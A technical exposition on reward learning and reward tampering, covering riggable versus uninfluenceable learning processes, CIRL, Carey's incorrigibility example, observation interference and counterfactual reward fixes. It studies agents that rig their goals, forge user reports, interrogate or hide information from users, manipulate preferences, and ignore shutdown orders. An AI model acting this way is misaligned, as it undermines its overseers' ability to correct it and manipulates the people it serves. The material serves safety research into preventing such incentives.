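In a causal graph of this setup, the reward function descends from the policy. Armstrong and colleagues would prefer a graph in which it descends only from the environment. The table compares the two graphs.

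| | Any learning process | The preferred kind |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows into the history | From the policy and the environment | From the policy and the environment |
| Arrows into the reward function | From the history | From the environment |
| Arrows into the reward | From the history and the reward function | From the history and the reward function |
| Path from policy to reward function | policy → history → reward function | None |

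In the preferred graph, the agent still learns about its reward function from the history, but the history is only evidence. A second rule, η, connects environments to goals, and η(R | μ) is the probability that R is the correct reward function in environment μ. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some η exists such that, for every history h and reward function R,

ρ(R | h) = sum over μ of η(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

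P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about its environment after seeing h. A fixed rule then converts this belief, and nothing else, into the agent's estimate of its goal.

Unriggability is a weaker condition that concerns only averages. The expected reward function after history h, written e(h), is the average of all the reward functions, weighted by ρ(R | h). A learning process is unriggable if, from every partial history onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for all policies, and riggable otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already defined unriggable events in the same way. In their concert example, whether somebody wears a wristband is riggable, since the robot hands out the wristbands, but the person's age is not.

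*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's own summary of the work, relates unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the principle in probability that you can't expect, on average, to change your mind in a particular direction. Suppose a coin toss determines the agent's goal. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one goal or the other, with equal chances. If it doesn't look, it considers both goals equally likely. Its average belief is the same in both cases, so looking is harmless. But if the agent can set the coin to heads or tails regardless of how it landed, it can make one goal certain, and the process is riggable.

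Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent's beliefs about its environment change as it gathers evidence, but the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief, whatever it decides to investigate. If the goal depends only on the environment, the goal's expected value can't depend on the agent's policy either.

It isn't always obvious from a description whether a learning process is riggable. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI system has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If the system must immediately ask a guard chosen at random and accept the answer, it cannot influence what it learns, though what it learns may be wrong. A more careful designer might let the system first work out which guard is truthful and then accept that guard's answer, but this process is riggable. If death is easier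 to provide than cake and the truthful guard will probably say "cake", the system can avoid asking, or force the guard to say "death".

### A child asks for career advice

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks either its mother or its father, hears "banker" or "doctor", and permanently adopts the matching reward function. Banking brings rewards more easily, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1.

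The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the answer the father would give. The child's rule for adopting a goal is the same in the three cases below, and only its beliefs about the parents differ.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
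|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents disagree: certainly BD | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child has a fact to discover. The rule η assigns the banker function to BB and the doctor function to DD. When the child hears "banker" from either parent, it knows that it is in BB, and the formula correctly gives the banker function probability 1.

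If all four environments are equally likely, the mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD) = 1/2 and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB) = 1/2, so the child cannot shift the average by its choice of parent. But no η can reproduce its learning process. When the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and it adopts the banker function with certainty. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so η would have to assign the banker function to BD with probability 1. When the father says "doctor", the child is equally likely to be in BD or DD, and it adopts the doctor function with certainty. By the same reasoning, η would also have to assign the doctor function to BD with probability 1, which is impossible.

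In environment BD, the child's choice of parent determines its career. The child can't exploit this because it doesn't know whether it is in BD or DB, but it could if it overheard the father say that he would recommend medicine. Asking the mother would then give an even chance of the banker function, worth 5.5 on average, while asking the father would give the doctor function, worth 1. The definition of unriggable requires equal averages after every partial history, so a process in which the child might overhear such a remark doesn't meet it.

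If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing from either answer. It chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because her answer is worth 10. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really learning. They also note that one can combine the child's learning process and its possible goals into a single fixed reward function, which here gives 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". A child with that fixed goal would behave the same way, so an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the child is rigging what it learns or pursuing a goal it has always had.

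### Reversing the goal without changing the average

Unriggability alone doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its goal. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and normally its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. It would then play white with the goal that black wins, or play black with the goal that white wins.

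The process is unriggable because the agent has a 1/2 probability of receiving the goal "white wins" and a 1/2 probability of receiving the opposite goal, whether or not it makes the swap. But the agent still gains by swapping, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If it could win half its games by trying and lose all of them at will, the swap would raise its expected reward from 1/2 to 1, and it would no longer try to play well.

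The average doesn't reflect this because the agent's score also depends on which goal it has in which situation. The swap leaves each goal equally frequent but assigns "white wins" to the games in which the agent plays black. A designer who checked only how often each goal was selected would therefore not detect the swap.

### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Suppose the child now also receives a penalty of 1 for asking its mother, whichever reward function it adopts.

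| | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher in both of the first two columns. A child that aims for the largest reward still asks the mother, because it then receives 9 instead of 1. It compares scores across the two columns, and accepts a lower score under every goal it might have to get the goal that gives higher scores.

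Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every possible outcome of the first is worse than every possible outcome of the second, according to every reward function the learning process might select. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses the worse policy. For each reward function, there is a threshold above the reward of every outcome of the worse policy and below that of every outcome of the better one. Because the process is unriggable, the average of the reward functions is the same under both policies, and so is the average threshold. The better policy scores above this average and the worse one below it, so an optimal agent chooses the better one.

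The converse involves relabelling, which means replacing the reward functions while leaving the rest of the learning process unchanged, including how the functions average. According to the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

The proof constructs the damaging labels. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected goals. One can give those two goals the following scores, and let every other course of action earn 0:

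| | Score by the goal expected after a | Score by the goal expected after b |
|---|---|---|
| Take a | 1 | −1 |
| Take b | 2 | 0 |

If the agent takes a, the first column applies and it earns 1; if it takes b, the second column applies and it earns 0. It therefore takes a, although b scores 1 point more than a in both columns. This construction always works for a riggable process and never for an unriggable one, because no relabelling can make an unriggable process riggable.

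The theorem doesn't imply that every agent with a riggable process will sacrifice reward. Without the penalty, the child that asks its mother loses no reward under either reward function. But this depends on the particular reward values in the example. The designers of a system that is still learning its goal can't count on favourable values, because they don't know which reward functions it will have to choose between. Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents in gridworld versions of the career example, and some of those with riggable processes asked pointless questions or avoided asking at all.

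A designer can make a riggable process unriggable by correcting the agent's reward, much as utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down. The designer chooses a default policy, calculates the expected reward function under it, and adds a correction that cancels any shift an action would cause in that expectation. Suppose the default action makes R the goal, while another action sets the goal to R or R′ by a coin flip. The average after the second action is ½R + ½R′, so the correction adds ½R − ½R′. The agent's goal is now 3/2 R − ½R′ if the coin selects R, and ½R + ½R′ if it selects R′. These two average to R, but the first has a negative weight on R′, so the agent gains by doing badly at R′, which people may well have wanted. A better method is to give the agent the goal it would have learned under a fixed policy, a counterfactual repair that makes any process uninfluenceable.

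### When unriggable amounts to uninfluenceable

The chess player and the second child have processes that are unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same probabilities for all observations and the same expected reward function after every history. The value of a policy depends only on these two things, so the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

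For the child who finds all four environments equally likely, an η that works assigns twice the banker function in BB, twice the doctor function in DD, and zero in the two environments where the parents disagree. When the mother says "banker", the child may be in BB or BD. The average of twice the banker function and zero is the banker function, which the original rule assigns. The same calculation applies to the other three histories.

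Sometimes the construction needs environments that could not exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers in advance, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then it sees both. It now knows which environment it is in. In BD it adopts the banker function if it chose the mother and the doctor function if it chose the father, so no assignment of goals to the four real environments works. The proof adds twelve more environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen gets the same probability, and the impossible ones cancel out, so the child's expectations about what it will see don't change.

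This equivalence is less reassuring than it sounds, because one can also describe the chess example in an uninfluenceable way. In this version, a hidden fact settles in advance whether the agent's goal is for white or for black to win, and the agent's action determines which colour it will play. If it does nothing, it plays the colour that has to win, and if it takes the action, it plays the other one. The probabilities and the optimal behaviour are the same as in the original example. But taking the action is now a sensible way to serve a fixed goal, because it puts the agent on the side that is supposed to lose. Whether the agent is manipulating its goal depends on which facts the designers meant the goal to track, and the equations alone don't determine that.

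In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman argues that even a learning process that meets the definition of uninfluenceable can give the agent an incentive to manipulate its teacher. His example is a process that always selects the same reward function, which measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent can't change which function it learns, so the process meets the definition, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman thinks this approach is probably a dead end, and would rather use causal models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

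His example doesn't refute any of the theorems, but it shows how narrow their guarantee is. The theorems concern which reward function the agent ends up with, while the agent in the example corrupts what that function measures. A designer would need other methods to prevent that. Holtman also raises a concern for which he found no clear example. If an agent can influence its reward function, a learning process that assumes it can't may rest on strange beliefs about the world and produce unsafe or wasteful results.

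### The same distinction in influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams to describe the same problem, and Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) translates between the two accounts. In these diagrams, each observation has two parts: the state, which the reward function scores, and the data, which the agent uses to learn the reward function. The user's true reward function is a separate hidden node, with an arrow to the data.

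The learning-process account treats the user's true reward function as part of the environment, along with everything else the agent doesn't know, instead of giving it a separate node. The environment in Armstrong's graph therefore corresponds to both the user's reward function and the rest of the world in the influence diagram. The learning process ρ corresponds to the rule the agent uses to estimate its reward function from the data.

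If the process is uninfluenceable, the two graphs look almost the same. In Armstrong's graph, the environment and η determine the observations and the reward function, while in the other graph the environment and the user's reward function determine them. Armstrong notes that these pairs match only as pairs, not item by item. His environment contains more information than the other graph's because it includes what the user wants, and η contains less than the user's reward function because it only translates facts into goals.

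Everitt and colleagues also use the terms slightly differently. They call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is the 2020 paper's definition of unriggable. The difference matters little for the designs Everitt and colleagues propose, since Armstrong and colleagues confirm that these are uninfluenceable in the stronger sense too. But a reader who thought the weaker condition was enough would accept the chess player's process as safe.

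In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey suggested a way to express the distinction in causal terms. Statisticians distinguish a treatment's effect on each individual from its average effect on a group. A drug that helps half of patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient. Carey guesses that an uninfluenceable process is one in which the agent's decision has no individual effect on the reward function, and an unriggable process is one in which it has no average effect.

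In the career example, if the parents agree, switching from one parent to the other changes nothing in any environment. If all four environments are equally likely, switching from mother to father changes the outcome from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB, so the two effects cancel. The chess player's swap changes its goal after every toss, and these effects also cancel.

Carey's guess needs a qualification, since the agent's decisions can affect its estimate of the reward function even if the process is uninfluenceable. Looking at the coin makes the agent certain of its goal, but it has no individual effect on the correct reward function, which the coin has already settled. With this qualification, the guess also explains why an influence diagram can establish uninfluenceability more easily than unriggability. If the diagram has no path from the decision to the correct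 reward function, the decision has no individual effect on it. An unriggable but influenceable process does have such a path, so we also need the probabilities to show that its effects cancel.

### Correction while the agent is running

The 2020 paper acknowledges a serious limitation, which is that a learning process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". People decide whether and how to intervene based on what the agent does and what it tells them. A policy that hides a mistake will therefore lead to different interventions from one that reveals it, so the expected reward function depends on the policy, which is the definition of riggable. In a simple case, the rocks-and-diamonds game, the final parameters depend on whether the agent walks past the user.

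Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must specify in advance which facts determine the goal and what counts as evidence for them, when they know least about what could go wrong. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" requires precise definitions of "ask" and "parent", or an agent could ask in a way that dictates the answer. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open, and also whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

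Under the assumptions discussed earlier, people can correct a TI-ignoring agent at run time without giving it a reason to interfere. An agent that plans for changes to its goal needs a guarantee that its plans can't affect those changes. That guarantee is very hard to give when the people correcting the agent at run time react to what it does.

Uninfluenceable learning also assumes that there is a fixed fact to learn. People's preferences change, and conversations with an AI system may contribute to the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models such changes and compares eight definitions of what it means for a system to be aligned with a person. All eight either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too averse to risk.

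## Does treating the goal as a hidden fact remove the incentive?

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. The simplest such fact is the intended reward function itself. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent maximizes R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ specifies what the designers want. The agent never observes Θ∗, but it treats data from the user (D₁, D₂ and so on) as evidence about it. The data can be instructions, demonstrations or corrections.

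*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known version, a game called CIRL in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot's aim is always to serve the human, and it gets better at this as it learns what she wants. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, and a robot that simply adopted that function as its own might try to get coffee for itself because people want coffee.

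The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one example, the human can make two office supplies, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.52 and she worked alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands this signal will then make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.

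### Scoring a plan by what the agent will learn

To evaluate a policy, a direct learning agent simulates complete episodes, including the data that the user would provide. Let h be the record of one episode, with its real past and simulated future. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the whole record:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × P(states and data in h | θ, actions in h)

P(θ) is the prior, the agent's initial belief that θ is the intended reward function. The other factor is the likelihood, which specifies how probable the record would be if θ were correct. The agent then scores each future state s by its average reward under the updated belief:

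U(s | h) = sum over θ of P(θ | h) × R(s; θ)

The value of a policy is the expected total of these scores over all the episodes it might produce.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer who saves effort by estimating Θ∗ from the data so far and scoring every simulated future with that estimate will produce a TI-ignoring agent. This agent plans as though its reward function will never change. It sees no benefit in asking a question, because its simulated futures leave out what it would learn from the answer.

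An illustration with invented numbers shows the difference. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the agent considers both equally likely. It earns 1 for serving the right goal and 0 for serving the wrong one. The user can send a report that is right 90% of the time. If an honest report says "diamonds", the probability that she wants diamonds becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

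If the agent writes the report itself, the report is equally likely to contain "diamonds" whichever goal is right, so the belief stays at 0.5.

| What the agent does | Reward it expects | Average reward it really earns |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without a report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obtains an honest report | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Forges a report, and its likelihood allows for forgery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forges a report, and its likelihood leaves forgery out | 0.9 | 0.5 |

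The agent in the first three rows would give up as much as 0.4 to get an honest report but nothing to forge one. The shortcut that ignores TI would score all these options at 0.5.

In the last row, the agent trusts a report that it wrote. It expects forging and asking to work equally well, so it will forge if that takes less effort. The result is worse if the agent predicts its own forgery correctly but still interprets the report as the user's. Suppose that serving rocks earns 2 when rocks are the right goal. The agent then expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from writing "rocks" and only 1.35 from an honest report. It writes "rocks" and actually earns 1 on average. The learning process is riggable again because the designers left the possibility of forgery out of the likelihood.

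### Why the agent wants better evidence

In the influence diagram for direct learning, arrows run from Θ∗ to the data and to the rewards, but no arrow runs into Θ∗, so the agent can't tamper with its goal. The agent can affect the data, since A₁ has an arrow to D₂, but D₂ affects rewards only through the agent's own later actions, along paths such as D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. By the information rule, the agent can therefore benefit from influencing the data only by making them more informative.

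Everitt and colleagues base this conclusion on their three earlier assumptions, adapted to the user's data: the data affect the world only through the agent, rewards do not depend on the data themselves, and Θ∗ does not affect the state directly. The third assumption would fail if a user who wants diamonds fetched some herself, because her messages would then also help the agent predict where the diamonds will be.

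In the rocks-and-diamonds game, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible and then pursues the goal it has learned. The TI-ignoring agent reached her only because she stood on its shortest route. While a direct learning agent is still uncertain about the user's goal, it also has a reason not to destroy a diamond, because she may want diamonds.

### A likelihood that the agent cannot learn

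An agent can learn how doors and levers work by trying them. Because it never observes the user's goal or the rewards that depend on it, it can't learn in the same way how a user with a given goal would behave. The designers have to write this part of the model by hand.

They usually assume that people choose well but make random mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person with goal θ makes choice c is

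P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c; θ)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × r(c′; θ)),

where r(c; θ) is the reward from the choice. If β is 0, she chooses at random; if β is very large, she almost always picks the best option. A forged or corrupted message needn't follow this pattern at all.

The sum in the formula also requires a list of the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the robot has the wrong list. In its opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

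They also simulated a person who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava and considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it drew badly wrong conclusions about her preferences. In their experiments with randomly generated lists, the median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong list often did no harm. Losses were largest when the robot wrongly believed the person had the best option and didn't know about other options she had. In the extreme case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of what she wants.

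Even a perfectly rational person may not be able to convey her goal by acting normally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents a proof of this for two goals that share an optimal action and a robot that assumes people act as if no robot were watching. If her true goal has one optimal action, a rival goal has that action and one other, and the robot initially considers the goals equally likely, seeing the shared action raises its belief in the true goal only to 2/3. In a navigation example, however, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a demonstration chosen to teach the robot conveyed more about the goal than an ordinary expert one, even though the robot expected expert behaviour.

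### When a confident agent ignores correction

A direct learning agent obeys an order because the order is evidence about what the user wants. It will ignore the order if its model implies that it contains no useful information. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows this with an example involving a single sign error.

In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action earns 1, and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error gives the agent the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then appears to earn 2 or 54, which is always more than the safe action earns. No evidence about θ can change the agent's choice, so it ignores the human's order to take the safe action and also a later order to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward.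 The other games earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

If engineers force the agent to shut down on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and then shutdown. But if the agent can avoid the place where the command works, the faulty version avoids it and the average is negative again. The inventors of CIRL proved in 2017 that an agent uncertain about its goal can benefit from letting people switch it off. Carey replies that such proofs assume a correct model, while a shutdown button exists for cases where something has gone wrong. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small verified module rather than on every part of the prior and the reward function being right.

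Disobedience can also be justified. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a series of independent decisions in which a human gives an order and the robot chooses whether to follow it. They prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the human's goal, does at least as well as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if every order the human gives is optimal.

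The proof and Carey's example describe the same agent under different assumptions about its model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less often than it should, and may get less reward than a blindly obedient robot. They recommend erring on the side of a more complex model, because irrelevant features make the robot more obedient.

They also propose a test in which the robot initially follows every order while checking whether its model could explain each order if it were the first one given. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, the test improved the performance of robots whose models had missing features and did not reduce the others' long-run performance. Carey objects that an agent protected against some modelling errors will still resist correction when its model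 has other errors.

### Pressing the user for answers

The incentive to make data more informative can itself cause problems. In the earlier illustration, one honest report gives the agent a 90% chance of serving the right goal, and following the majority of three independent reports would raise that to 97.2%. Certainty would be worth 0.1 more than a single report, so if the reward function contains no penalty for bothering the user, the agent has a reason to keep asking. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A complete model of her wishes would include her wish not to be interrogated, but the designers have to include that possibility in the prior.

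An agent can also extract information without asking for it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). Assistance games are the wider family that includes CIRL, and in the partially observable versions neither player sees everything. Suppose a customer is choosing between two products, and a review shows that one is better in every respect. Her choice will reveal nothing about her tastes. If the assistant hides the review, she has to rely on her tastes, and the assistant can learn about them from her choice.

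Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares the human's goal may need to hide information for this reason if the human considers only the immediate results of her choices. The incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences. Designers can often give her a way to do so, which suggests a practical safeguard. But the assistant may still hide information if the human fits the Boltzmann model and makes more mistakes when she sees all the facts.

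### If there is no fixed goal to discover

CIRL defines θ as static, so if the user's preferences change, the designers must decide which preferences count as Θ∗. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user named Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at that time, turning him into a believer yields a net gain from the third step onwards.

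Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this result if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, and will even reverse a spontaneous change of mind. Using initial preferences also doesn't always stop the system from changing a person's preferences. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates being one and rates each further step at −10.

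The agent couldn't determine which of Bob's or Derek's preferences should count by learning more about them. Carroll and colleagues point out that pairing the same numbers with a different story can make the influence seem desirable. They propose allowing influence only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

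*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption that θ is static. It lets θ change from round to round, even in response to earlier rounds, and scores each round by the preference held at the time. But it doesn't settle whether a preference the assistant helped to create should count. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that being uncertain about which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain about whether she has one.

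Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly construct their preferences while expressing them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A question may therefore change the preference it was meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, which requires deciding what kinds of influence are acceptable.

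Their argument implies an extra arrow in the influence diagram, from the agent's action to the user's later preferences. If those preferences determine the reward, the agent can again earn more by changing them, along the same kind of path that gave the standard RL agent a reason to tamper. Direct learning is therefore most convincing for tasks where the user's goal is stable and already formed, such as delivery to a particular address.

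### Keeping the power to replace the learning process

Everitt and colleagues propose a hybrid for cases in which the learning process turns out to be faulty. The agent still learns about its goal and plans for what it will learn, but it ignores the possibility that someone will later replace the learning process, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores later changes to its reward function. At each step, it evaluates simulated futures with its current learning process.

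Suppose a bad likelihood makes the agent dismiss the user's corrections as uninformative. Sending more corrections won't help, because the agent interprets them with the same likelihood. In the hybrid design, the user can instead install a process that always returns the reward function currently in force. The agent has no incentive to resist this, since it plans as though the old process will continue. After the switch, it is an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, and the user can correct its reward function directly.

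The hybrid also inherits the indifference of TI-ignoring agents, so it has no reason to protect the replacement mechanism. Until the user intervenes, it still acts on its faulty beliefs, so an agent with Carey's sign error could take the disastrous action before anyone noticed. Designers have to separate messages that count as evidence from commands that replace the process, and make sure the commands work even when the agent considers them mistaken. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

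## Can the agent be scored by the goal it would have been given without its influence?

Direct learning needs a hand-written model of how a user with a given goal would behave. Designers can avoid writing one by giving the agent a different hidden fact to discover, the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an example in which people tell a new agent to maximize the reward function described on a note in an envelope. Their instruction can refer to three different notes.

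| The note that counts | Can the agent choose its own goal? |
|---|---|
| The one somebody wrote an hour ago | No, because the note already exists |
| The one that will be in the envelope in an hour | Yes, by writing the note itself |
| The one that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on | No, because its own note isn't the one that counts |

Under the third instruction, the agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by this because it learns nothing about what a person would otherwise have written. As with the first instruction, the agent can discover the goal but can't change it. But here nobody can ever check directly what the goal is, because people did turn the agent on.

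### Building the counterfactual goal

The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers first choose a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that nobody optimizes. For each possible environment μ, they consider the histories that this policy would produce, and which reward functions the original learning process ρ would select after each one:

η(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | safe policy, μ) × ρ(R | h)

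This gives a rule η that maps environments to goals. The agent then applies the rule to its beliefs about which environment it is in, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. The agent's actual actions affect only its evidence about the environment. If the child in the career example has the safe policy "ask your mother", the child's correct goal is whatever she would say, and the father's answer matters only as evidence of what she would say.

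Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to their concert robot, which gave everybody a wristband so that it could earn more by serving drinks. Their safe policy is to check everyone's ID. The reward for a drink now depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband under that policy, and therefore on the customer's age. Handing out wristbands no longer raises that reward.

In the model, half the attendees are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly from their appearance two times in three. Serving someone who looks old enough earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and serving someone who doesn't loses 1/3. The robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. It doesn't check ID itself, because a check lowers its reward by 1 and would add only about 1/3 to its expected reward. The safe policy would earn −1 on average, since it checks every ID and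 then serves drinks at random. This low reward does no harm, because the robot never has to follow the safe policy.

### Two worlds in one graph

Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a twin network, a kind of causal graph that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl described in 1994. The network has two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. A tilde marks the counterfactual copy.

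| | Actual world | Counterfactual world |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | The agent | The safe policy |
| States | S₂, S₃ | S̃₂, S̃₃ |
| Implemented reward functions | Θ₂, Θ₃ | Θ̃₂, Θ̃₃ |
| What enters the agent's reward | The states | The reward functions |

Both worlds start from the same state and share the same hidden facts, such as what the user wants. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), so each reward has one arrow from the actual world and one from the counterfactual world. No path leads from the agent's actions to Θ̃₂ or Θ̃₃. The graph also no longer contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which gave the standard agent a reason to tamper.

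The actual reward function still influences the agent's later actions, because it is evidence about the counterfactual one. By the information rule, the agent's only possible reason to influence Θ₂ is to make it more informative about what the function would have been under the safe policy. This conclusion depends on the same three assumptions as TI-considering optimization. As with direct learning, the agent could still press its user too hard for answers.

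### Computing the score

To evaluate a candidate policy, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the rest of the episode under that policy, including future states, its own actions and every update to the implemented reward function.
2. It combines this prediction with what has already happened and uses Bayes' rule to infer the hidden facts. In the published algorithm, it draws a likely value for Θ∗, the intended reward function.
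3. It goes back to the start of the episode and simulates the safe policy with the same Θ∗. This produces the counterfactual reward functions.
4. It scores the states from step 1 by the reward functions from step 3, and adds up the results.

The agent repeats these steps many times to average out chance, does the same for every other candidate policy, and takes the first action of the best one.

In the rocks-and-diamonds game, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the reward function can predict that, under this policy, the function would have given +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Its scores then match the intended rewards, so it brings the diamond.

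Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, the counterfactual agent doesn't need to meet the user if it already knows what she would do. Her position still matters, because the algorithm scores each state by the function that would have been in force at that time. If the safe policy needed twenty steps to reach her, the initial function would apply to those steps, and the agent would earn reward for rocks.

### The career experiments

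Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a gridworld version of the career example, four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, in the second square from the left, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The square to the north has money, for a banker, and the square to the south has a stethoscope, for a doctor. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and the first answer settles the agent's goal.

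The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every move. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. An agent that has asked nobody gives each function a weight of one half.

The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses the repaired version, with the safe policy "east, east, east", which reaches the mother and then ends the episode by hitting the wall, so its correct goal is the one the mother would state. Both agents used Q-learning, with random exploratory moves 10% of the time and at most ten steps per episode. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The table shows each agent's best policy, the reward it expects, and the reward it earns according to the mother's answer.

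| What the agent believes | Agent | What it does | Expected reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Standard | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the money at once | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Standard | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
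| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Standard | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Both | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its learning process gives the banker reward function full weight only after it has heard her answer. It therefore takes five moves to walk to her, back again and up to the money, when it could have reached the money in one. The detour lowers its total reward by 0.4 under both reward functions.

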